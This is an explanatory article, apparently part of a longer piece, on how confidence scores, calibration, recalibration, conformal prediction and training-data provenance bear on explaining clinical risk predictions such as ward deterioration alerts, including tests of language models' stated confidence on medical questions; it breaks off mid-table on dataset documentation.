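# Confidence estimates, training-data provenance and feature attributions as explanations for high-stakes AI decisions

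## What a prediction is and what might explain it

A predictive system is software that learns from past cases to output a probability, class or score for a new case. Hospitals use such systems to find patients who may soon get worse, and lenders use them to estimate who will fail to repay a loan. The doctor or the applicant usually sees a single number, and often wants more information before acting on it or accepting it. The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to provide that information. Three common candidates are confidence scores, training-data provenance and feature attributions. A confidence score is the number a system reports as the probability that its output is right or that an event will occur. Training-data provenance is an account of where the training cases came from and what they left out. Feature attributions divide the score among the inputs that produced it.

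Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish a narrow sense of "explanation", which covers only the model's inner processes, from a broad sense, which covers anything that helps a person understand the system, including its data, performance and uncertainty. Confidence estimates, training-data provenance and feature attributions all qualify in the broad sense, but only feature attributions qualify in the narrow one. The broad sense suits high-stakes decisions better, since a nurse deciding whether to wake a doctor has no reason to care whether an answer describes the model's inner processes or something else about the system.

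### One patient, one number

A hypothetical 71-year-old patient is on a general medical ward, two days after coming in with a chest infection. She breathes 24 times a minute, and her last blood test showed a somewhat high lactate of 3.1 millimoles per litre (lactate tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen). At two in the morning, the hospital's deterioration model estimates a 0.30 probability that she will die on the ward or move to intensive care within the next 24 hours. The alert threshold is 0.20, so her nurse gets an alert.

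The 0.30 is an estimate of risk, not a diagnosis. *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) distinguishes diagnostic systems, which look for a condition that is usually already present, from risk models, which estimate the chance of something that has yet to happen.

Taken at face value, the number also means that seven in ten patients with her score will not deteriorate, so the alert is more likely to be false than true even when the model is working properly. The choice of threshold depends on how the harm of a false alarm compares with the harm of a missed case. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an ovarian cancer model, where a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. In general, a threshold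 of t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false alarms per true case. At 0.20 that is four, so this hospital has in effect decided that catching one deteriorating patient is worth up to four wasted visits. A hospital with fewer doctors at night might decide otherwise. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold be justified on medical grounds rather than chosen to maximise a statistical index.

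### From records to a score

For example, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe a deterioration score that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for hospital wards. They divided 901,491 past admissions in Illinois into eight-hour blocks. For each block, they took the data in the patient's record at the start and noted whether the patient died on the ward or went to intensive care before the block ended. The result is a table in which each row is a list of numbers followed by a yes or no for that outcome.

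Each of those numbers is a feature, meaning an input to the model. eCARTv5 has 97. Some are obvious, such as age, heart rate and laboratory values. Others are less so, such as the time of day, trends in earlier measurements and what nurses wrote down about the patient. Developers also have to decide what to do when a value is missing. Churpek and colleagues carried the last known value forward, but for only 24 hours with lactate, partly because clinicians tend to order that test only for patients who are already getting worse.

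The model is trained using boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no splits ("respiratory rate above 22?") that ends in a number. Training starts with the same constant for every patient. The algorithm compares that constant with what happened, grows a small tree to predict the remaining errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the running total, and repeats, often hundreds of times. Nobody specifies at any stage that lactate matters, or why it might. To score a new patient, the software runs her features through every tree, adds up the outputs to get a sum s, and converts s to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For the patient on the ward, s is about −0.85, which gives 0.30.

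A programmer can inspect every split in those trees, but this does not help much. One tree is easy to follow. With several hundred, each correcting the total of those before it, the same respiratory rate may raise the sum in one place and lower it in another, depending on her age and blood pressure. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that "black box" can mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. Publishing the model solves only the second problem. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) likewise notes that a fully accessible "white box" may still be opaque. These models can be opaque even to the people who built them. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, observes that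 machine-learning methods typically yield no simple equation, and that sometimes even the predictors a model uses are unclear.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Hospital wards used warning scores long before they had boosted trees. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) fits in one table, which *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System* reproduces. A heart rate of 40 or below scores three points, a normal one scores none, and the total is the sum of the points for all the vital signs. The current British version, NEWS2, runs from 0 to 20, and according to *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, a total of 7 or more requires urgent review by a senior clinician. The model is readable by design, so a nurse can redo the sum on paper and see which sign took the patient over the threshold.

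A post hoc explanation is an account of what an unreadable model does, produced by a separate method after training. Feature attributions for boosted trees or neural networks are examples. Such an account is nearly always an approximation or a summary, which is the basis of Rudin's objection. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original. She therefore wants high-stakes decisions to rest on readable models, and she denies that this must reduce accuracy, at least when the data have structured, meaningful features.

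In *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar accept that readable models often match opaque ones but do not consider them a complete solution, because opaque models are standard for images and text and the rationale of a nominally readable model can be too complex to follow. Readability also depends on a model's size, not just its type. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) note that a deep decision tree may be harder to read than a compact neural network.

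A readable score answers one kind of question very well but leaves others unanswered, a further limit that the dispute tends to obscure. NEWS2 is about as readable as a score can be, but its table doesn't show how often patients with a total of 7 go on to deteriorate, or whose experience the points reflect. They reflect expert opinion, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* explains, and they leave out age, frailty and laboratory results, so the patient's lactate would not count at all.

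### What someone might ask about the 0.30

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) treats an explanation as an answer to a question and presents a bank of questions that users ask AI systems. The bank has nine categories, including why the system gave this output, why it did not give another, what would have to change to get a different one, how well the system performs, and what data it learned from. For the patient on the ward, five questions cover most of what needs explaining.

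| Question about the 0.30 | Information that bears on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How sure is it? | Confidence score | Whether the stated probability matches what happens to such patients |
| Does it apply to this patient? | Training-data provenance | How much any mismatch matters for her |
| What drove it? | Feature attribution | Whether those features have anything to do with her illness |
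| What would change it? | None of the three directly | Whether changing the score would help her |
| Was the system tested? | None of the three | Everything, until someone produces the test |

In the first row, "how sure the system is" is ambiguous for a risk model, because the 0.30 is itself the confidence score. It may be that three in ten patients very like her deteriorate, or the training data may have included few patients like her, making 0.30 a poor guess. The probability alone doesn't show which is the case.

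The score may not apply to this patient if there is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. If the training hospitals saw few people over 70, or used different rules for sending patients to intensive care, the nurse has a reason for caution that the score itself doesn't reveal.

"What drove it?" is probably the hardest of the five questions to pin down, though it sounds the simplest. It may be a local question about one output, such as what raised this patient's risk tonight, or a global question about the whole model, such as which features matter most across all patients. The answers can differ completely. Respiratory rate could dominate the model overall while contributing almost nothing to the output for a patient who is breathing normally. Liao and Varshney suggest that a doctor wants the global picture while learning to use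 the system and the local one when treating someone. NEWS2's table provides both, but a post hoc method needs a separate calculation for each. Even a local question needs to be more precise because, as *Null importance* (2026) argues, feature importance is a family of questions whose answers depend on what one means by relevance.

A counterfactual explanation shows what would change the score, which a feature attribution does not directly do. It is found by searching for an altered set of inputs that produces a different output. For instance, the search might find that with a lactate of 1.5 and everything else the same, her risk would be 0.18 and no alert would go out. Imrie and colleagues caution that counterfactuals are not unique, so one that leaves her respiratory rate unchanged does not show that changing it would have had no effect.

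Testing means running the finished model on patients it did not learn from and comparing its scores with what happened. Van Calster and colleagues call this internal validation when the patients come from the same population as the training data, and external validation when they come from another place, period or setting. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank cases that have the event above cases that do not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so dividing every score by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though the patient's 0.30 would become 0.003 and her alert would disappear. Catching that error requires checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.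 Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", since a good result applies only to the place and time of the test.

The table does not cover some questions. If the patient's daughter mentions that her mother is not herself tonight, the nurse needs to know whether the 0.30 already includes that information or should be adjusted for it. Rudin raises this problem with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and a judge who does not know that cannot correct for it. A plain list of the model's inputs would help a lot, but neither a confidence score nor an attribution limited to the top few features provides one.

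### Explaining the model and explaining the illness

The nurse most urgently needs to know what is wrong with the patient and what to do about it, and the model's workings may not contain the answer. Rudin specifies that an "explanation" of a black-box model refers to how the model works, not how the world works. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn clinical researchers in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that explanations of a predictive model describe associations it has learned, which may not be causes.

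Lactate shows how much an explanation of the model's score can differ from an explanation of the patient's illness. Since clinicians tend to order the test when they are already worried, a model could learn to associate the mere presence of a lactate result with deterioration. An attribution that credited "lactate measured" with part of her 0.30 would then describe the model correctly, but it would not explain her illness, because ordering a blood test does not make a patient sick. The counterfactual has the same weakness, since entering 1.5 in place of 3.1 lowers the score without changing the infection. Imrie and colleagues say that counterfactuals can be causal for the model without being causal for the world that the data describe.

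Explanation methods differ in what they try to describe. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) contrasts methods that are true to the model, which show the features it uses, with methods that are true to the data, which may give weight to a feature the model doesn't use because it is correlated with one the model does use. Neither kind of explanation is a diagnosis, and developers have had to build separate models to recommend treatment. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026), a team that includes six of the people behind eCARTv5, did so in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*.

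In lending, by contrast, the model's output is the main or only cause of a refusal. If a higher income would have moved the score past the cut-off, it would also have got the applicant the loan. An accurate explanation of the model's output therefore also explains the refusal, which is what the applicant cares about. On the ward, the model predicts an event in the patient's body but does not cause it, so explaining the prediction does not necessarily explain the event.

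### The claim to test

That contrast illustrates a more general claim by Markus and colleagues, who argue that "the reason to demand explainability determines what should be explained." They list three reasons: to check the model for other properties, such as fairness or robustness; to justify a decision to colleagues or patients; and to learn something new from the patterns the model found. They hold that faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model does, matters most for checking and discovery, while it matters more for justification that the listener can follow the explanation. They offer this as a guide for choosing among XAI methods, and they concede that the benefits of explainability still need proof in practice.

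The claim about methods can be extended to information of any kind: the reason for wanting an explanation determines what it must contain. The nurse has to decide whether to call a doctor, the patient may want to know why people are suddenly at her bedside, and a regulator has to decide whether the model should be on the ward at all. If the claim is right, one standard display cannot serve all of them. The claim would be wrong if a single item, such as a well-tested probability, were enough for everyone. It would matter little if people who got exactly the answer they asked for made no better decisions than people who saw only the 0.30.

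## Confidence scores: what calibration promises and where it fails

To check a score of 0.30, we need to count how many patients deteriorated by the next night among many who received that score. One patient's outcome isn't enough, because the score is compatible with her either deteriorating or not.

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p that it gives out,

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p,

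where Y is 1 for a patient who has the event and 0 for one who does not. In other words, of all the patients with a score of p, a fraction p have the event. The definition also works for a system that picks an answer and attaches a confidence score to it. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, write the same condition with "the chosen answer is right" in place of the event.

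Calibration always refers to some population. Suppose the hospital that first tested the deterioration model reviews 1,000 patients scored 0.30, and 300 of them deteriorate within 24 hours. The model is calibrated at that score for that hospital's patients. A second hospital installs the same software, but only 150 of its own 1,000 patients scored 0.30 deteriorate. The risk there is 0.15, which is below the alert threshold of 0.20, so under the hospital's own rule these patients should not trigger alerts. All 1,000 do, and the nurses get nearly six false alarms per true case instead of the four that the threshold allows.

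### Measuring miscalibration

The crudest check, calibration-in-the-large, compares the average score with the overall event rate. Statisticians usually report it as a calibration intercept, which is the constant they would have to add to the log-odds of every score, ln(p/(1 − p)), to make the predicted number of events match the observed number. Zero is ideal, a positive intercept means the scores are too low, and a negative one means they are too high. Going from 0.30 to 0.15 lowers the log-odds from −0.85 to −1.73, so if all scores in the second hospital are off by the same amount in log-odds, its intercept is about −0.89.

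A model's scores can be right on average but too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest. The calibration slope is meant to detect this. It is b in the fitted equation logit(P(Y = 1)) = a + b × logit(p), where p is the model's score and logit means log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, usually because the model has learned quirks of its training cases that don't recur elsewhere. With a slope of 0.5 and a = 0, patients scored 0.90 have a risk of 0.75, and those scored 0.10 have a risk of 0.25.

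The Brier score is the average of (p − Y)² over all patients, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. A patient scored 0.30 adds 0.49 if she deteriorates and 0.09 if she doesn't. The average is 0.21 for the 1,000 patients in the first hospital and 0.15 for those in the second, so the Brier score is better in the hospital where the model is miscalibrated. This happens because, for patients who share a score p and have an observed event rate r, the Brier score equals r(1 − r) + (p − r)². Only the second term measures miscalibration, and in the second hospital it is 0.0225. The first term depends on how common the event is and is smaller for rare events. Brier scores from hospitals with different event rates therefore can't be compared directly.

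Machine-learning papers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the analyst sorts cases by score into bins, typically ten, and finds the absolute gap between the mean score and the observed rate in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The second hospital's patients have a gap of 0.15. The result depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and errors in opposite directions within a bin can cancel out. Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, consider a plot more informative than any summary number. The plot has estimated risk on one axis and the observed proportion on the other, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal.

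A well-calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose 5% of ward patients deteriorate and a model predicts 0.05 for every patient. Its prediction matches the overall rate, so its ECE is zero, and its Brier score is 0.0475, much lower than either figure above. But its AUC is 0.5, and it would never send an alert.

Some real methods tend in that direction. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting better confidence scores from MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on questions about medical images. A prompting method called SteerConf had an ECE of 0.050 on one benchmark, against 0.184 for their own training method. But the AUC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.693 for SteerConf and 0.926 for theirs. They attribute this to methods like SteerConf bunching the scores near the average accuracy,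 which lowers the ECE but makes right and wrong answers hard to tell apart. ECE and the Brier score can also disagree. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, which tested two models on oral blistering diseases, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 had nearly equal Brier scores for their chosen answers (0.104 and 0.109) but very different ECEs (0.251 and 0.083). A vendor that reports only one measure could pick the one that makes its model look best, so a hospital should ask for both the plot and the AUC.

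### Scores that travel badly

The second hospital is invented, but the problem is common. In *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which patients would stay in hospital more than 12 days after abdominal aortic repair. They trained it on 556 patients at one hospital in Guangxi, China, and tested it on 232 at another. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.971 to 0.958, but the calibration intercept rose from 0.005 to 1.633.

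An intercept of 1.633 multiplies the odds by about five, so a predicted risk of 0.30 corresponds to an actual risk of roughly 0.69. Hu and colleagues had chosen 0.30 as their cut-off for flagging a patient. At that cut-off, the model flagged 104 of 114 long stays (91.2%) in the training hospital and 60 of 82 (73.2%) in the other hospital. The AUC does not show this problem because it depends only on how the model ranks patients.

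The likely cause is that the second hospital kept its patients longer, 13.7 days on average against 11.3, so more of them crossed the fixed 12-day threshold. Hu and colleagues suggest differences in care pathways, discharge policies or referral patterns. They also find the slope of 0.859 reassuring because it did not differ significantly from 1. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.634 to 1.085, so the scores may well also be too extreme.

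The slope was the bigger problem in *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures* (Shi, Sapbamrer and colleagues, 2026), which developed a model on 373 older patients with diabetes and tested it on 140 at a different hospital. At 12, 24 and 36 months, the slopes were 0.9, 1.0 and 1.19 in the original data and 0.5, 0.75 and 0.44 in the new data. These slopes come from straight lines through observed and predicted risks, rather than log-odds. On the 12-month line for the new hospital, predicted risks of 20% and 60% correspond to about 16% and 36%, so no single constant would correct both. The test had only 90 fractures, so the exact figures are rough, but Shi and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model before relying on its absolute risks in a different population.

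Comparing two hospitals can only show that calibration may change, not how much it varies. Barreñada and colleagues examined this variation in 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72% across centres, even after they merged the smallest ones. ADNEX takes the type of hospital into account, but it still underestimated the risks overall. Their plots have two bands around the average calibration curve. The confidence interval shows how precisely the study has located the average. The prediction interval shows where a new hospital's curve is likely to fall, so it is the one a hospital needs when deciding whether to install a model. It stays wide if hospitals really differ, however many patients the study includes.

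### Recalibration

A hospital that has recorded its patients' outcomes can correct the scores without retraining the model. Platt scaling takes the sum s that the model computes before converting it to a probability, and replaces the usual formula with 1/(1 + e^(−(a + b·s))). The analyst chooses a and b to fit the outcomes of local patients who were not in the training data. At the second hospital, a = −0.89 and b = 1 would turn the patient's 0.30 into 0.15.

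Temperature scaling is simpler still. It divides s by a single number T, and a T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, 2017) made the method popular. It showed that modern image and text classifiers were often overconfident and that this one adjustment removed much of the calibration error. Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected score never goes down as the original score goes up. The algorithm sorts patients by score and, wherever a higher-scoring group has a lower event rate than the group before it, merges the two and gives them their joint rate. The resulting staircase can follow almost any pattern, including random ones if there are few patients.

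Temperature scaling can fail badly because it has only one adjustable number. It could lower a score of 0.30 to 0.15, but only by also raising 0.70 to 0.85. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) gives a more extreme case. MedGemma stated confidences of 0.9 to 1.0 on images of bowel tissue but got only about 40% right. No temperature can move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so the fitted temperature rose to 200 and squeezed nearly every score to about 0.5. A more flexible correction reduced the calibration error, but the scores still didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

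That last limit applies to all three methods. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to the stated confidence of open models answering questions about medical images. For open-ended questions, the average ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.042 with Platt scaling and to 0.035 with isotonic regression, but the AUC of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, stayed at 0.710. A correction that only stretches or shifts the scores leaves the cases in the same order, so a confident mistake still ranks above a hesitant correct answer. Improving the ranking requires new information, and when Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether the answer depended on the image, the AUC rose by 5.3 percentage points on average.

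### Finding the cause first

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to adjusting a model as soon as somebody finds it miscalibrated, though not to recalibration in general. They argue that the right correction depends on why the scores are off, which can't be determined from the numbers alone.

In their main example, Hospital A builds a model of cancer recurrence and Hospital B finds it miscalibrated, because pathologists at the two hospitals grade tumours differently. Hospital B recalibrates the model. If Hospital B's grading is unusual, the original model remains better for most other hospitals. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the original will soon be better at Hospital B too. The recalibrated model looks equally good on paper whether or not either condition holds.

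The argument is even stronger on the ward. The second hospital might record 150 deaths or moves to intensive care instead of 300 for several reasons. Its patients may be less ill, in which case 0.15 is the right score. It may have few intensive care beds and keep very sick patients on the ward, so that equally ill patients have fewer recorded events. Or its nurses may already respond to such patients quickly enough to prevent many of the events. In the second and third cases, recalibration would silence alerts for patients who need attention, and the data would appear to justify it.

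Swaminathan and colleagues collect published cases in which researchers did look for the cause. A model of delirium in intensive care overestimated the risk in a multinational study, perhaps because units differed in how they admitted and sedated patients. A prostate cancer model was built on data from a screening trial in which staff asked every man about his family history. In ordinary records, doctors tended to write down a family history only if it was striking, so a "yes" there was a stronger sign of risk. Unlike a local correction, a finding like this helps every hospital that uses similar records. Local correction is also hard. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and few could run their own validation study.

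Following their advice takes time, and they admit that finding causes also takes expertise and data that a hospital may lack. Meanwhile, the second hospital's nurses are answering 850 false alarms per 1,000 alerts of this kind. But comparing the two hospitals' rules for intensive care, and reading a few dozen records of patients who had alerts but no event, would often distinguish the three explanations above without a full causal study. That seems a reasonable minimum before anyone changes the scores.

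Hu and colleagues chose not to recalibrate their aortic model on the hospital they used for testing, because they wanted a fair test and doubted that a correction fitted to one hospital would work at another. They now plan to collect 50 to 100 consecutive cases at each new site and adjust the intercept there. Swaminathan and colleagues criticise a similar approach, but Hu and colleagues at least have a plausible cause in mind and intend to measure how discharge practices differ.

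### What 0.30 says about one patient

Even in the first hospital, where 300 of 1,000 patients deteriorated, the score may not describe this patient well. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 are frail, and 200 of those deteriorate, compared with 100 of the other 500. The risks are 40% and 20%, which average to 30%, so the model passes the calibration test even though its score is too low for the frail patients and too high for the others.

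Splitting the patients by lactate as well gives four groups of 250, with these risks:

| | High lactate | Normal lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 50% | 30% |
| Not frail | 30% | 10% |

Suppose the patient on the ward, who has a high lactate, is not frail. Her risk is 20% if she is grouped with non-frail patients, 40% if she is grouped with high-lactate patients, and 30% if she is grouped with patients who are both. A person belongs to many groups with different event rates, and the rates alone don't determine which one applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve it, because adding her age, infection and breathing rate makes the group more like her but leaves fewer patients to count. Eventually she is the only member, and there is no rate for her.

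Multicalibration partly addresses this problem by requiring P(Y = 1 | score = p, patient in G) = p for every group G in a long list of groups, some of which overlap. The usual algorithm finds a group and a score level where the average score is off by more than some tolerance, shifts those patients' scores by the difference, and repeats. Each correction lowers the average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process ends. In this example, it would first change the scores to 0.40 for frail patients and 0.20 for the others, then find that lactate still matters within each group, and end with the four risks in the table. But the algorithm can only use groups that can be identified from the records, so it can't correct for frailty if nobody records it. Small groups may also have too few patients to show an error reliably.

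The same table shows how two equally good models can give one patient different scores. One model uses only frailty and the other uses only lactate. Each gives 0.40 to half the patients and 0.20 to the other half. Both are calibrated, with the same AUC and Brier score. For this patient, the frailty model gives 0.20 and the lactate model 0.40. Real models have more features in common, but retraining on a slightly different sample, or from a different random starting point, can also change individual scores without changing overall performance. The patient's score therefore depends partly on which model the hospital installed, and the hospital may have had no reason to prefer that model.

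When a model estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating at 30%, both her outcome and the estimate itself are uncertain. If 3,000 of 10,000 very similar patients deteriorated, her risk is almost certainly between 29% and 31%, but nobody knows whether she will deteriorate. If 3 of 10 did, the best estimate is still 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60%. Data from more such patients would narrow that interval, but reducing the uncertainty about her outcome would require measuring something new about her.

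The nurse's options determine whether she needs to know how good the estimate is. If the threshold of 0.20 correctly weighs false alarms against missed cases, and she can only choose whether to call the doctor now, then an average risk of 0.30 justifies the call however wide the interval is. The interval matters when she could also repeat the blood test or check again in half an hour, because more information is most useful when the estimate is uncertain. The interval doesn't cover every source of error, however, because it assumes that the similar patients came from a hospital like hers.

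### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Suppose a second model scores the possible causes of the patient's decline: pneumonia 0.55, a clot in the lung 0.25, heart failure 0.15 and anything else 0.05. The hospital would build a set with 90% coverage as follows.

1. Take 999 past patients whom the model did not learn from and whose true cause is known.
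2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause. A high result means the truth surprised the model.
3. Sort the 999 results and find the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For the new patient, keep every cause for which 1 minus its probability is at most 0.80. That means every cause with a probability of at least 0.20.

Her set contains pneumonia and a clot in the lung. The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If she is exchangeable with the 999 others, meaning that she could equally well have been any one of them, her result is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its scores are uncalibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets.

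The method is less helpful for the 0.30 itself, because with only two outcomes the set can contain one, both or neither, which is less informative than the probability. It can also mislead when an event is rare. If 5% of patients deteriorate, a set that always contains only "stays stable" has 95% coverage but misses every patient who deteriorates.

Coverage is also an average over patients. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the total, and for 70% of the rest, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as guaranteed. But the error rate for the smaller group is 30%, three times the overall rate of 10%. A hospital can repeat the procedure separately for each group if it knows which groups to separate and has enough past patients in each. Without further assumptions about the data, however, no method can guarantee 90% coverage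 for every combination of patient characteristics unless its sets become too large to use. The rank argument also fails in a hospital with different patients, because the new patient is no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

### Confidence from language models

Clinicians also ask questions of language models, which answer in text. A user can get a confidence score from one in three common ways: asking it to state a number, asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back, or, if the developer allows it, reading the probability the model assigned to its answer while generating it. These scores can differ widely. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave an older open model, LLaMA-3-8B, exam questions with the correct option removed, its stated confidence averaged 0.97, while the internal probability of its chosen option averaged 0.28.

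Confidence scores from repeated sampling tend to be better calibrated than those a model states. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* repeated each case 20 times and found that a measure of agreement between answers had an ECE of 0.119 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 0.208 for the first confidence score the model stated. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 0.266 and 0.340. But a model can make the same mistake every time, so sampled confidence can still be too high. Byun and colleagues tested eight open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families, and the models' sampled confidence exceeded their accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points.

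The most recent medical results are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested it on exam questions, research abstracts and difficult published cases. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on Spanish specialty exams and 52 case descriptions, each with a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one. The table gives the results with the model's default reasoning setting.

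| Test of GPT-6 Sol | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy when it stated at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, some unanswerable | 97% | 83% | 86% |
| Questions about research abstracts | 92% | 78% | 86% |
| Difficult published cases | 91% | 82% | 91% |
| Rheumatology exam questions | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Rheumatology case descriptions | 81% | 77% | 100% (23 answers) |

The same model is therefore very well calibrated on one medical test and clearly overconfident on another. In the first row, GPT-6 Sol made 237 errors, 180 of them with a stated confidence of at least 90%. The percentages that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report imply that about 148 of the 237 errors were on questions whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer", including questions about an organ that does not exist. The model got 94.6% of questions with an ordinary correct answer right.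 Much of its overconfidence came from failing to recognize that a question had no answer. The prompt had not warned it that some questions might have none. A warning might have helped, since adding one in an earlier test on the same benchmark raised GPT-4o's recognition of such questions from 3.7% to at least 44%.

Other tests found the same weakness. On 500 ordinary exam questions, Tahermazandarani and colleagues found GPT-5 well calibrated, with 81% mean confidence and 83% accuracy. They then replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose a wrong answer in 81% of cases, and its mean confidence fell only to 69%. Its confidence still carried some information, since it gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. In rheumatology, Madrid-García and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol on 18 further cases in which the right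 diagnosis was missing from the list. It never chose "none of the above" when they added that option. On a ward, the right diagnosis may not be on the list, so good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence that confidence scores will be reliable when a doctor most needs a warning.

GPT-6 Sol also changed its answer in 6 of the 52 rheumatology cases when Madrid-García and colleagues ran them three times with identical instructions, although its overall accuracy was the same each time. A single model can therefore have the same problem as a set of near-equal models, since its answer for a particular patient may change even when its average accuracy is stable.

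Some models state almost the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a version of Gemini reading heart tracings gave a mean confidence of 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. Its Brier score of 0.400 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared the confidence of Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini with that of three dermatologists on the same photographs. The correlations were between 0.05 and 0.18, so a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a doctor would not pick out the ones that doctors found hard.

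Stated confidence can be informative. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot study that varied the strength of the evidence in invented cases, found this for medical models, though it covered only one diagnostic contrast. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 exam questions to six models and found average ECEs from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 scored 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094. ECE varied more by specialty than by model. Averaged over the six models, it was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so an overall figure can hide poor calibration in one specialty, just as it can for a subgroup of patients. With only 100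 questions per specialty, some of that spread is probably noise.

There appear to be no medical calibration measurements yet for the current frontier models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The closest evidence comes from general tests of slightly older models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was right on 94.8% of the answers to which it gave a confidence of at least 90 out of 100, close to its average stated confidence of 94.5. When the relevant evidence was harder to find, its accuracy in that band fell to 88.9%, but its stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers in the same confidence band, with an average confidence of 98.5, and got 82.9% of them right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 general questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated and that the most accurate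 model was not the best calibrated, so a hospital cannot assume that the next version will do better.

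## Training-data provenance: whether the model fits this case

Calibration and accuracy figures apply to the patients on whom they were measured. Before relying on the 0.30, the nurse would want to know whether the model was trained on patients like hers, in a hospital like hers, which training-data provenance is supposed to show.

### What a provenance record contains

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the documentation of a medical dataset should cover, mostly under six headings.

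| Part | What the developer should state | How it could matter for the patient on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Source sites | Which hospitals, and who can get care there | Large teaching hospitals may move patients to intensive care sooner |
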